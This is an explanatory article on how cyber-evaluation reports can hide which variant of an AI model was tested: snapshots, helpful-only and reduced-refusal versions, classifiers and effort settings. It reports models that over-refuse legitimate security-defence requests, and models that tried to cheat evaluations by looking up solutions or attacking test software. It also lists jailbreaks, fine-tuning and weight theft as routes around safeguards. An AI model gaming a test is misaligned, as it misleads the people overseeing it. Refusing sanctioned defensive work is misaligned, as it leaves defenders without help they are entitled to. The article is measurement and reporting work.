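# Reporting Which Model Variant Was Tested in AI Cyber Evaluations

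## How one model name comes to cover several tested systems

An offensive cyber evaluation measures how well an AI model can attack computers by finding a flaw in a program, using that flaw to break in, or moving between machines on a network. AI developers run these tests to decide what protection a model needs before release. Government institutes and security firms also run them, partly to warn defenders about capabilities attackers may soon have. The public usually sees the result as a number beside a model's name.

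Several distinct systems can share one public model name. Each is a variant of the model, and variants can differ in their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), their settings, or the safeguards around them. In 2026 people disagreed over whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this was partly because some people relied on scores from an early internal version and others on scores from a much stronger "April" version.

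### The common forms of test

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise. The designer hides a string of text, the flag, where only a successful break-in can reach it, and the model solves the task by returning it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes one type in which the flag is on a virtual machine running faulty web software. The model has to exploit the fault over the network, run its own code on the machine and read the flag. OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common attack tools, makes 16 attempts at each exercise, and reports "pass@12", a measure that credits the model if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

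CTFs test skills separately, but a real intrusion combines many of them. A cyber range is a simulated network built to test them together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Nobody defended the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

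Other benchmarks use vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic and Mozilla built one around flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in the next release. The model starts from one of 50 crash categories and tries to turn it into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It attacks the browser's JavaScript engine, which the testers run without the sandbox that would normally contain an intruder. Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

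Developers now rely heavily on benchmarks of this last sort because strong models have saturated the easier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench, a collection of web-application vulnerabilities, for this reason. The replacements are becoming saturated too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, although OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities during training inflated the score.

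Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the variant. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pools what the model achieved over five attempts and gives full credit for a vulnerability if any attempt succeeds in running arbitrary code. Anthropic calculates its percentage from three randomly chosen trials. The two companies' ExploitBench scores would therefore not be directly comparable even if both had described their variants perfectly.

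### From training to release

A model's weights change throughout training, and the developer saves copies along the way, called snapshots here and checkpoints in many sources. Training is the earliest stage at which the tested system can differ from the released one, because a tester may receive a snapshot that the developer then trains further. To address this, Anthropic uses the final snapshots in its evaluations unless it specifies otherwise.

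After the initial training on large amounts of text, the developer trains the model to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline harmful requests. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. For testing, a developer may also make a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones, or a reduced-refusal model, which refuses less often but may still refuse some requests.

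A helpful-only model can be an earlier stage of the ordinary model, from before it was trained to refuse, but sometimes developers have to build one specially. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for refusal and other goals together, which leaves no earlier stage to test. A specially built model may not have exactly the same skills as the released one. On two of OpenAI's biology tests, a helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and 0.45, while the ordinary model scored 0.40 and 0.42. The helpful-only model did worse on the first test and better on the second, though both differences are small and could be noise.

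At release, the developer adds further safeguards around the model. Anthropic screens all traffic to Fable 5.1 with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Traffic that looks related to hacking goes on to a cyber classifier, a separate program that helps decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI runs a similar two-stage monitor, reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger it, and lets people who verify their identity and purpose apply for looser limits. A test run without these safeguards measures a system that most users cannot access.

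These outer layers complicate the relation between names and weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and the two names mark different safeguards. On most interfaces, when the classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A test of hacking through Fable 5.1 would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8, which is the reason Anthropic gives for publishing no cyber scores under the Fable name. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it considers risky, so two customers can send the same request to the same weights and get different treatment.

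Users can also choose a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it answers or acts. Some products also run several lines of work in parallel. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation added. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for Pro and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. At the high end, OpenAI's in-house experts ran Astra against a widely used browser at a setting called Ultra, with up to 64 subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a task). Astra produced a working chain of exploits after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some production protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. A user on a low setting sees the same model name but has much less attacking capability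 available.

Finally, a developer can train a specialised version from a model it already has. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models of different size and cost, called Sol, Terra and Luna. A month later, the company added GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on Sol. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the extra training was meant to make the model better at specialised work, such as finding zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's makers), and to make it refuse less. A difference in score between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber can therefore come from greater skill or from fewer refusals.

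### Who tests, and when

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and it also gives outside evaluators versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a "representative launch checkpoint" and a second checkpoint with reduced refusals. CAISI's specialists tested the launch version and switched to the second checkpoint when the first refused. They found a marginal gain over an earlier OpenAI model, a result that describes the two variants used together. OpenAI also had Irregular, a private security lab, test both GPT-5.5 and Astra.

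Outside testers often have to work before launch, when the final version may not exist yet, because developers want the findings before deciding whether to release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on 23 April. The checkpoints differed slightly from the deployed model, and SecureBio planned to run its tests again. This was a biology evaluation, but cyber testers face the same time constraint.

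Results appear mainly in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's testing and safety. Testers also publish on their own sites, as AISI does and as Irregular did with *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. These publications vary widely in how much detail they give, which is one reason for proposed reporting standards such as STREAM. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview says the model could process up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in each attempt on the ranges, but identifies the system only as Mythos Preview. Developers can also mislabel their own results. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures and corrected the effort level it had given for a result on Vending-Bench, which is not a hacking test. The company logged the changes openly. Still, if the people who ran the tests can mix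 up two variants, outside readers will do so more often.

### Underlying and accessible capability

Whether it matters which variant was tested depends on whether the reader wants to know about underlying or accessible capability. Underlying capability is what a model can do when no safeguards limit it. Accessible capability is what a given user can get from a deployed version with its safeguards on. A deployed version is one that some group of users can use.

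Underlying capability matters even when the safeguards look strong, because an attacker might get around them. Bowen and colleagues list several routes: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse), fine-tuning services that let customers retrain a model, and theft of the weights. To measure underlying capability, a tester needs to turn the outer filters off, set effort high, and use a variant that does not refuse, since a refusal looks like an inability. OpenAI's biology results for Astra suggest how large this error can be. The model scored 63% on one set of laboratory questions, and 90% once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. The higher figure is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

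Measuring accessible capability requires testing the deployed version with everything switched on and stating whose access is being measured. OpenAI offers approved defenders a tier with looser safeguards, called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of proof-of-concept exploit writing, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Both figures are accurate, each for users with that level of access. Neither establishes what a determined attacker could do, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat any test of a safeguarded model as a lower bound on possible harm.

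Readers cannot reliably tell from the phrase "without safeguards" which kind of capability a score describes. In one short passage, Anthropic uses it for both helpful-only versions and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it evidently still had its trained refusals and lacked only the outer filters. Refusals can hardly have affected the Firefox test result, because the model succeeded in 98% of trials. But when a score is middling, readers cannot rule out that some failures were refusals.

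### Five facts to look for

A reader who wants to know what a cyber score describes needs answers to five questions:

1. Which snapshot did the testers use, and did the developer release that same one?
2. Had the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, or removed or weakened that training for the test?
3. Which surrounding safeguards were on, and for what kind of account?
4. What effort setting did the model run at, and did it work in parallel?
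5. Had the developer fine-tuned the model towards cyber work, or away from it?

Readers can try the five questions on one row of a results table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The table's columns are named Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long attack tasks, the first four columns give scores for Mythos 5.2 (76.3%), Mythos 5.1 (61.7%), Opus 5.5 "without safeguards" (67.6%) and GPT-6 Cyber (61%). Anthropic labels each of these cells, and its notes say that models ran at their highest available effort unless marked otherwise. This answers the fourth question fairly well and the third in part. The table doesn't give snapshots or show whether Opus 5.5 kept its trained refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model judging by its name, is in a general model's column. A footnote adds that each lab's scores come from different tasks,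 so the 15-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber would be hard to interpret even with answers to all five questions.

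## Snapshots: results from before the final version

Two tests use the same snapshot of a model only if all the saved weights match. Effort settings and filters are not part of the definition, but snapshots saved a week apart count as different systems. A snapshot is a stored file, so a developer could identify it exactly with a date or serial number. In practice, people who report test results tend to describe snapshots with adjectives, some of which imply much more than others.

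### Early, near-final, representative, final

"Early" is the least informative label. From it, readers can learn only that a later snapshot exists, not how much training came between the two or how far the model improved. "Pre-release" is slightly better because it names the event that followed, but it fits the last snapshot before launch as well as one from two months earlier. "Near-final" implies that training continued after the test but changed little. Even a snapshot taken shortly before the final version could behave differently from it, since a developer can use a short last stage of training to change what the model refuses.

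OpenAI describes the main version of GPT-5.5 that it gave AISI and CAISI as a "representative launch checkpoint", which is harder to interpret. "Representative" suggests a stand-in, since the word would be redundant for the launched weights. But in its account of CAISI's work, OpenAI also writes of "the launch versions of the model", which sounds like the launched model itself. On the weaker reading, OpenAI claims only that the checkpoint was similar to the launched model, and it doesn't explain in what respect or how anyone checked.

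"Final" is the only one of these words that means the tested snapshot is identical to the released model. It is a useful label because the developer could check it by comparing the two files. It still needs a date, because a developer can update a model after launch and keep the name, so a score for the final snapshot at launch may not describe what customers are using six months later.

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes the systems it gave five outside testers in four different ways. AISI and CAISI had the "representative launch checkpoint". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had "a representative checkpoint of the final model". For Irregular's cyber tests, OpenAI gives only the name GPT-5.5. It acknowledges a difference from the deployed model only for SecureBio's biology tests, where it says the checkpoints differed "slightly" and the strong results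 came from the later of the two. This description is the most useful to a reader, although it is also the least flattering to the evaluation. However, OpenAI judged the differences to be slight before SecureBio had repeated its tests on the deployed model.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. AISI published its first results that month, reporting that the model fully completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

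The post gave only the model's public name, although in November 2025 AISI had described one system in a set of alignment tests as "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5".

At the end of April, AISI published results for GPT-5.5, and journalists compared them with the Mythos figures. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had fully completed The Last Ones twice and Mythos Preview three times, and that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities.

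In May, AISI disclosed that it had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview since its first post. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates".

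The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Anthropic had rolled out the newer snapshot to partners, and Epoch AI dates the partners' access to 7 April. If both are right, Glasswing members already had the stronger version when AISI published its figures for the weaker one.

Epoch calls the two versions "Early" and "April". These names can be confusing because AISI published the "April" version's range results in May, while AISI's April post evidently describes the "Early" version.

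### What ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts per snapshot, a doubled success rate could be due to luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The two snapshots completed The Last Ones 9 times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good at it and those 9 successes were split at random between two groups of ten attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as 6 and 3, in either direction, about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). For Cooling Tower, all 3 successes would fall into the same group about 21% of the time (p ≈ 0.21). Both figures are well above the 5% threshold below which researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant.

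The success rate of each snapshot is also very uncertain. With 3 completions in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10 it runs from about 26% to 88%. Against an earlier result of 3 in 10, the newer snapshot would have needed 9 completions for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each snapshot.

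That many attempts might be affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full-length range run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 40 more would cost about $3,400. Mythos Preview is more expensive, and staff also have to review what the model did, which probably costs more than the computing.

The snapshots differ in the same direction on both ranges, so it makes sense to combine the results. An exact test that compares the snapshots within each range and then pools the evidence gives p ≈ 0.07. This is suggestive but does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold, and the test assumes that attempts are independent.

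Small samples are much less of a problem when results are lopsided. By December 2026 AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. When one system always succeeds and another always fails, four attempts with each are enough to bring the probability of seeing such a split by chance below 5%. Both Mythos snapshots scored in the middle of the scale on The Last Ones, where ten attempts are least informative.

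### Other evidence that the snapshots differed

The range counts alone therefore don't establish that the newer snapshot was better, though I think other evidence makes it very probable.

The early snapshot failed at Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the IT sections, which the newer snapshot got past. According to Epoch, every other model had also failed in all of its attempts. If any strong model could occasionally solve Cooling Tower by luck, some of those attempts would probably have succeeded.

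Beyond the final counts, AISI's staff could compare how many steps each snapshot completed for a given amount of computing, and they judged the newer snapshot's cyber results to be stronger. Cheating is unlikely to explain the gain. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by looking up solutions or attacking the test software. But staff read the transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no published success came from cheating.

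A third result comes from AISI's May post, which reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower test suite on every attempt. In the same test, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, although it averaged only about 70% on AISI's expert-level CTFs. A model could therefore have a perfect record on the long tasks and a middling score on the expert ones, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview had improved since April.

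More training on the same model could double its success rate on a long range because small improvements at each step compound. As a rough model, suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. If the chance of completing each step is q, the chance of finishing is q³². A completion rate of 30% then requires q to be about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires about 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, so these aren't estimates of Mythos Preview's reliability. Still, a developer could truthfully call two snapshots slightly different when one completes twice as many attacks as the other.

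### Epoch's comparison with GPT-5.5

The broadest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tried in June to work out why people disagreed about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch describes the early version of Mythos Preview as "very close" to GPT-5.5 but gives no interval for it.

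On this account, both sides of the dispute had a point, since they were often discussing different versions. Epoch also attributes the confusion to the benchmarks. On many of the ones people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version, both models scored close to the maximum, so any gap between them was hard to see. Newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym left more room for higher scores.

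If older benchmarks made strong models look alike, they could also have made the early Mythos version look closer to GPT-5.5 than it was. Some of the apparent gap between the two Mythos versions might then come from a change of benchmarks. Epoch's appendix doesn't include a matched comparison that would settle this. It lists a score from the early version for CTI-REALM, a Microsoft test in which models write rules for detecting attacks, and one from the April version for ExploitBench.

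The index is not fully independent of AISI's work, because AISI's ranges are among the benchmarks that most raised Mythos Preview's position. ExploitGym is more valuable as separate evidence. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities, so a few lucky attempts can't change the score much. The intervals for the April version and GPT-5.5 overlap between 3 and 5 months, but this probably exaggerates the doubt about which model was ahead, because part of the uncertainty is in the trend line, which is the same for both.

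Given all the evidence, there is probably a real difference between the snapshots, but its size is much less certain. "Twice as good" would be a poor summary of 3 and 6 successes in ten.

### Three results for GPT-5.5

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also changed, but here the cause is unclear. OpenAI published the first figure in its system card. A week later, press coverage such as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported a second figure from AISI's post. AISI gave a third in May. Scores on AISI's expert-level CTFs changed over the same weeks.

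| Publication | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, expert CTFs | GPT-5.5, expert CTFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April post | 3 of 10 | – | 73% | – |
| OpenAI, system card of 23 April | – | 1 of 10 | – | 66.7% |
| The Decoder, on AISI's late-April results | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI, May post | 6 of 10 (newer snapshot) | 3 of 10 | – | – |

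Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) disagrees with the third row. It quotes an Ars Technica report that credits GPT-5.5 with 3 completions and Mythos Preview with 2. The figures were probably swapped by mistake, since Axios and The Decoder both report the reverse and AISI had already published 3 for Mythos Preview.

There is little evidence that OpenAI, like the developer of Mythos, also sent AISI a newer snapshot. AISI's May post attributes the Mythos change to a newer checkpoint but gives no reason for the GPT-5.5 figure. OpenAI updated its system card on 24 April, but the update added information about safeguards for developers' access to the model. The card doesn't specify whether the launch checkpoint or the one with reduced refusals produced the single completion. The natural place to look for an explanation is AISI's late-April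 post, *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*.

One small clue suggests that a different variant was involved. The Decoder's article on the May results reproduces AISI's chart for The Last Ones and calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber, the name of a separate variant. AISI's text uses the name GPT-5.5. If The Decoder's label is right, the 3 completions may belong to a different system from the one in the April card. But a caption in a news article is weak evidence, and it couldn't explain the earlier move from 1 to 2.

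Chance could explain the whole sequence. Comparing 1 success in 10 with 3 in 10 gives p ≈ 0.58, so a tester who ran the same snapshot twice could easily get both results. The total stayed at ten each time, which suggests that AISI ran a new set of attempts, replaced some runs or rescored them, rather than adding attempts to the first ten.

The CTF scores are another reason for caution. Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% in AISI's first post to 68.6% in the late-April reports. A newer, stronger snapshot would be expected to score higher, so something else probably changed, such as the tasks, the scoring or the particular runs. AISI does change its full suite, which had 95 tasks in the late-April reports and 96 by July. For comparisons over time, it used a fixed subset of 70 tasks.

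AISI averaged five runs per task, and all the late-April expert scores fit a set of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts. If there were 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 went from 70 successes to 75, while Mythos Preview went from 77 to 72. Each total changed by five, the number of runs per task, so one repaired or rescored task could account for either change. Ordinary variation across many tasks could also account for them. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both OpenAI's card and The Decoder's report, so any change to the tasks must have left its total unchanged. OpenAI gives a margin of error of ±15.9 points for GPT-5.5's first score, more than three times the size of these shifts.

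### Older models in a comparison

Snapshots also matter for the models used as comparisons. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI notes that its scores for previously launched models come from their "latest versions" and may differ slightly from the values it published at launch. It repeats the note in *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the card for a related model.

This is a sensible choice for customers, who can only choose between the versions available today, but it works less well for measuring progress between releases. Suppose a model scores 50% at launch, an update raises it to 55%, and its successor scores 65%. The successor's card would show a gain of 10 points, while a comparison of the two models at launch would show 15. A reader could find the 50% on the old card but would not know why the number had changed. OpenAI warns that its evaluations vary somewhat from run to run, and it sometimes changes the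 tests. For GPT-5.5, it recalculated older models' scores on a health benchmark after updating the way it ran the test.

Apollo Research used a different baseline in the same card. It compared its GPT-5.5 checkpoint with pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. For example, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, against 17.3% for the GPT-5.4 checkpoint. The card therefore includes results for GPT-5.4 both as a pre-launch snapshot and as the latest version available in April 2026. Readers shouldn't combine the two sets of results as if they described one system.

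The choice can affect other people's analyses. When OpenAI's cards gave different scores for the same model on CVE-Bench or its CTF set, Epoch used the most recent score. If an update had improved the model in the meantime, a graph ordered by release date would show it as more capable at launch than it was, and the next model would look like a smaller improvement. Epoch's article doesn't indicate how often this happened, and the effect may be negligible.

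### The dispute over o1

People were already arguing about untested final versions in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. o1 scored below its earlier preview version on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks. The analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, and guessed that it had compressed the weights too far or cut the thinking time. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that some of the benchmarks had not been run on the release version. In another thread, Roon wrote that the tests for dangerous capabilities had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

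In a cyber test, a model that doesn't follow all of its instructions may call a tool in the wrong format or submit its answer in the wrong place, and so fail a hacking exercise it could otherwise solve. A later snapshot that follows instructions better can score higher even if its hacking skills have not improved.

*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, made the complaint most forcefully. It objected that OpenAI had presented the results under the name of a model it had not fully tested. It also objected on safety grounds, because OpenAI ran these tests to find out whether o1 was dangerous and rated the cybersecurity risk as low. Supporting such a rating requires some idea of the most the released model could do, and results from a weaker checkpoint give only a minimum.

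Roon's defence was that rapid progress forced OpenAI to write system cards more often, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show its full abilities. The second point doesn't answer the objection, because an underestimate is most harmful when a test is used to certify safety. The point would be stronger if OpenAI had shown that the release version was also well below the danger threshold. thezvi sent the company a draft on 11 December asking which results described the released model, and had received no substantive reply two days later.

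Public evidence doesn't show how much using the older checkpoint affected the results. Roon's posts were informal and gave no side-by-side scores for the two versions. Poor test conditions could also have lowered o1's scores. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks, estimated that about 70% of o1's failures in its own evaluation were probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly. thezvi suspected similar problems in OpenAI's cyber tests. If so, even the released snapshot might have scored well below its real ability.

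## Models trained or altered to refuse less

Two variants from the same week of training can get very different cyber scores if one declines tasks that the other attempts. Testers who want to measure underlying capability therefore ask for a variant that refuses little or nothing. Developers supply several kinds, which differ more than their names suggest.

### What the names mean

"Pre-mitigation" is the strongest of these labels. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures applied, so that it refuses no requests. They add that it should be at least as capable as the released model on uncontroversial subjects, where neither refuses. The term also implies that the model existed before the safeguards were added.

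A "helpful-only" model is one that was not trained to refuse. Anthropic used the term for a version of Claude Opus 5 that it tested on running an online influence campaign without human help. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill required, while the fully trained model refused to take part. The refusal alone would not have shown whether Opus 5 could run such a campaign.

"Low-refusal" and "reduced-refusal" describe only how a model behaves, and they don't specify how often it refuses. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for skills relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Bowen and colleagues object that nobody outside the company could tell how often that version refused. OpenAI doesn't give a refusal rate for the reduced-refusal GPT-5.5 checkpoint that AISI and CAISI received. A reduced-refusal model can still refuse some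 requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests in a company benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

The terms used for a model's safeguards can also make it unclear which ones were removed. OpenAI uses "reduced-safeguard configurations" for outside tests, including one for AISI with the cyber classifiers disabled. Disabling a classifier doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training. In 2024, Meta described its CyberSecEval 3 cyber tests as partly "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the supposedly unrestricted models kept refusing. Meta had probably removed the outer filters and left the refusal training in place. Anyone who took "without guardrails" to mean "pre-mitigation" would have mistaken some of those refusals for a lack of skill.

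A developer that trains a model for helpfulness and refusal together never has an unmitigated version of it. If refusal training comes last, the developer can save a snapshot before it, but some safety measures will already have been applied. OpenAI, for example, filters some harmful material out of its training data, so even the earliest snapshot of GPT-5.5 was not strictly free of mitigations.

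Other variants are finished models that somebody has altered to refuse less. Outsiders can do this to any open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), and they release the results under names such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, warn that such a name is only the publisher's description. It doesn't establish that only the refusals changed. A score "without safeguards" therefore applies to the particular variant tested, and two teams that each made a helpful-only version of the same model could get different scores.

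### How refusals distort a score

Suppose a model solves a share p of the tasks in a test and refuses a share r. It attempts 1 − r of the tasks, so its success rate on those is p/(1 − r). Without refusals, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of the tasks it refused, so its score would be between p and p + r if removing the refusals did not change its performance on the other tasks.

In a test of 100 tasks, a model might solve 48, refuse 20, and try and fail at 32. The tester would report a score of 48%, although the model solved 60% of the 80 tasks it attempted. Without refusals, it would have scored between 48% and 68%.

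The 60% is the model's "real" score only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, so that the model would have solved 12 of the 20. This is doubtful in cyber tests, because models tend to refuse the tasks closest to a finished attack, and those are often the hardest.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of refusals obscuring what a model can do. The researchers made three separate requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write a full exploit. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the requests they classed as safe, but succeeded 78.1% of the time when it complied. It refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, so the 78.1% measures only how well it finds and explains flaws. Opus 5.5 may be a very strong model held back by caution, but these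 results don't show how many of the exploits it could write if it didn't refuse. They leave the same gap for four of the other six closed-weight models.

The distance between the two bounds is always r, so the refusal count is the most useful extra number a tester can publish. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to disclose how far refusals affected a result, for instance by giving the number of items refused.

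Without that count, readers can still put an upper limit on r, because it can't be larger than 1 − p. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal CTFs, so refusals can have lowered its score by at most 3.3 points. The same model averaged 28% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attack tasks. Based on that score alone, refusals could have lowered the result by as much as 72 points.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, with individual rates from 6.6% to 19.5%. If two models each solved 60% of the tasks they attempted but refused at those two rates, they would score about 56% and 48%, an 8-point gap caused by refusals rather than hacking skill. The models refused 30.5% of prompts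 that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them, so a tester could shift a score by rewriting the instructions. These rates come from conversations and may not apply to long agent runs.

The design of a test can shrink or magnify the effect of refusals on a model's score. OpenAI's older CTF test counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that refused at random half of the time would refuse all 12 attempts on only about one task in 4,000, so its refusals would hardly show. But repeated attempts don't help if a particular task always triggers a refusal. Occasional refusals lower scores much more on long cyber ranges. If a model with perfect skill had a 2% chance of refusing at each of 32 steps, and one refusal ended the run, it would complete only 52% of its runs.

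A model can do much of the work before it refuses, which makes refusals harder to count. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal. They also found 12 sessions, across Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, that ended in a refusal after the model had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files. A tester who scored those sessions as failures would miss that work, which an attacker with access to the files could have used.

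Evaluators also have a reason to check where refusals come from. In the same experiment, 99.5% of recorded refusals for the closed-weight models came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model, so a variant with less refusal training would have scored little better behind the same filters.

### Two counts for biology, one for cyber

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports a lower and a higher score for one biology test, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The lower is the ordinary score, and the higher counts all refusals and all cautious, incomplete answers as successes. OpenAI says it does this to avoid underestimating the model.

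In the next card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the same test with refusals marked wrong, and 83.8% with them counted as correct. The gap implies that the model refused about 19% of the questions and answered almost exactly 80% of the rest correctly. OpenAI's expert baseline is also 80%, so GPT-5.4 is well below the experts, level with them or above them, depending on whether refusals are counted as wrong, left out or counted as correct. The 65% figure is a little too pessimistic, because each question has four options and guessing on the refused ones would have raised the score to about 70%.

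OpenAI describes no second count for any of the cyber tests in the GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 card. For several of these tests, the omission probably makes little difference. GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on the CTFs and passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, where one success in 16 trials counts as a pass. Refusals could affect the CVE-Bench score more, because OpenAI averages the success of single attempts and each refusal counts as a failed attempt.

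GPT-5.5 failed only one cyber range scenario, which required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic to steal a key. Readers can't tell whether it tried and failed 16 times or declined. GPT-5.4 failed a firewall evasion scenario that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, and it may also have declined. OpenAI could resolve both cases by adding a column for refusals to the table.

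### Testing before and after safeguards

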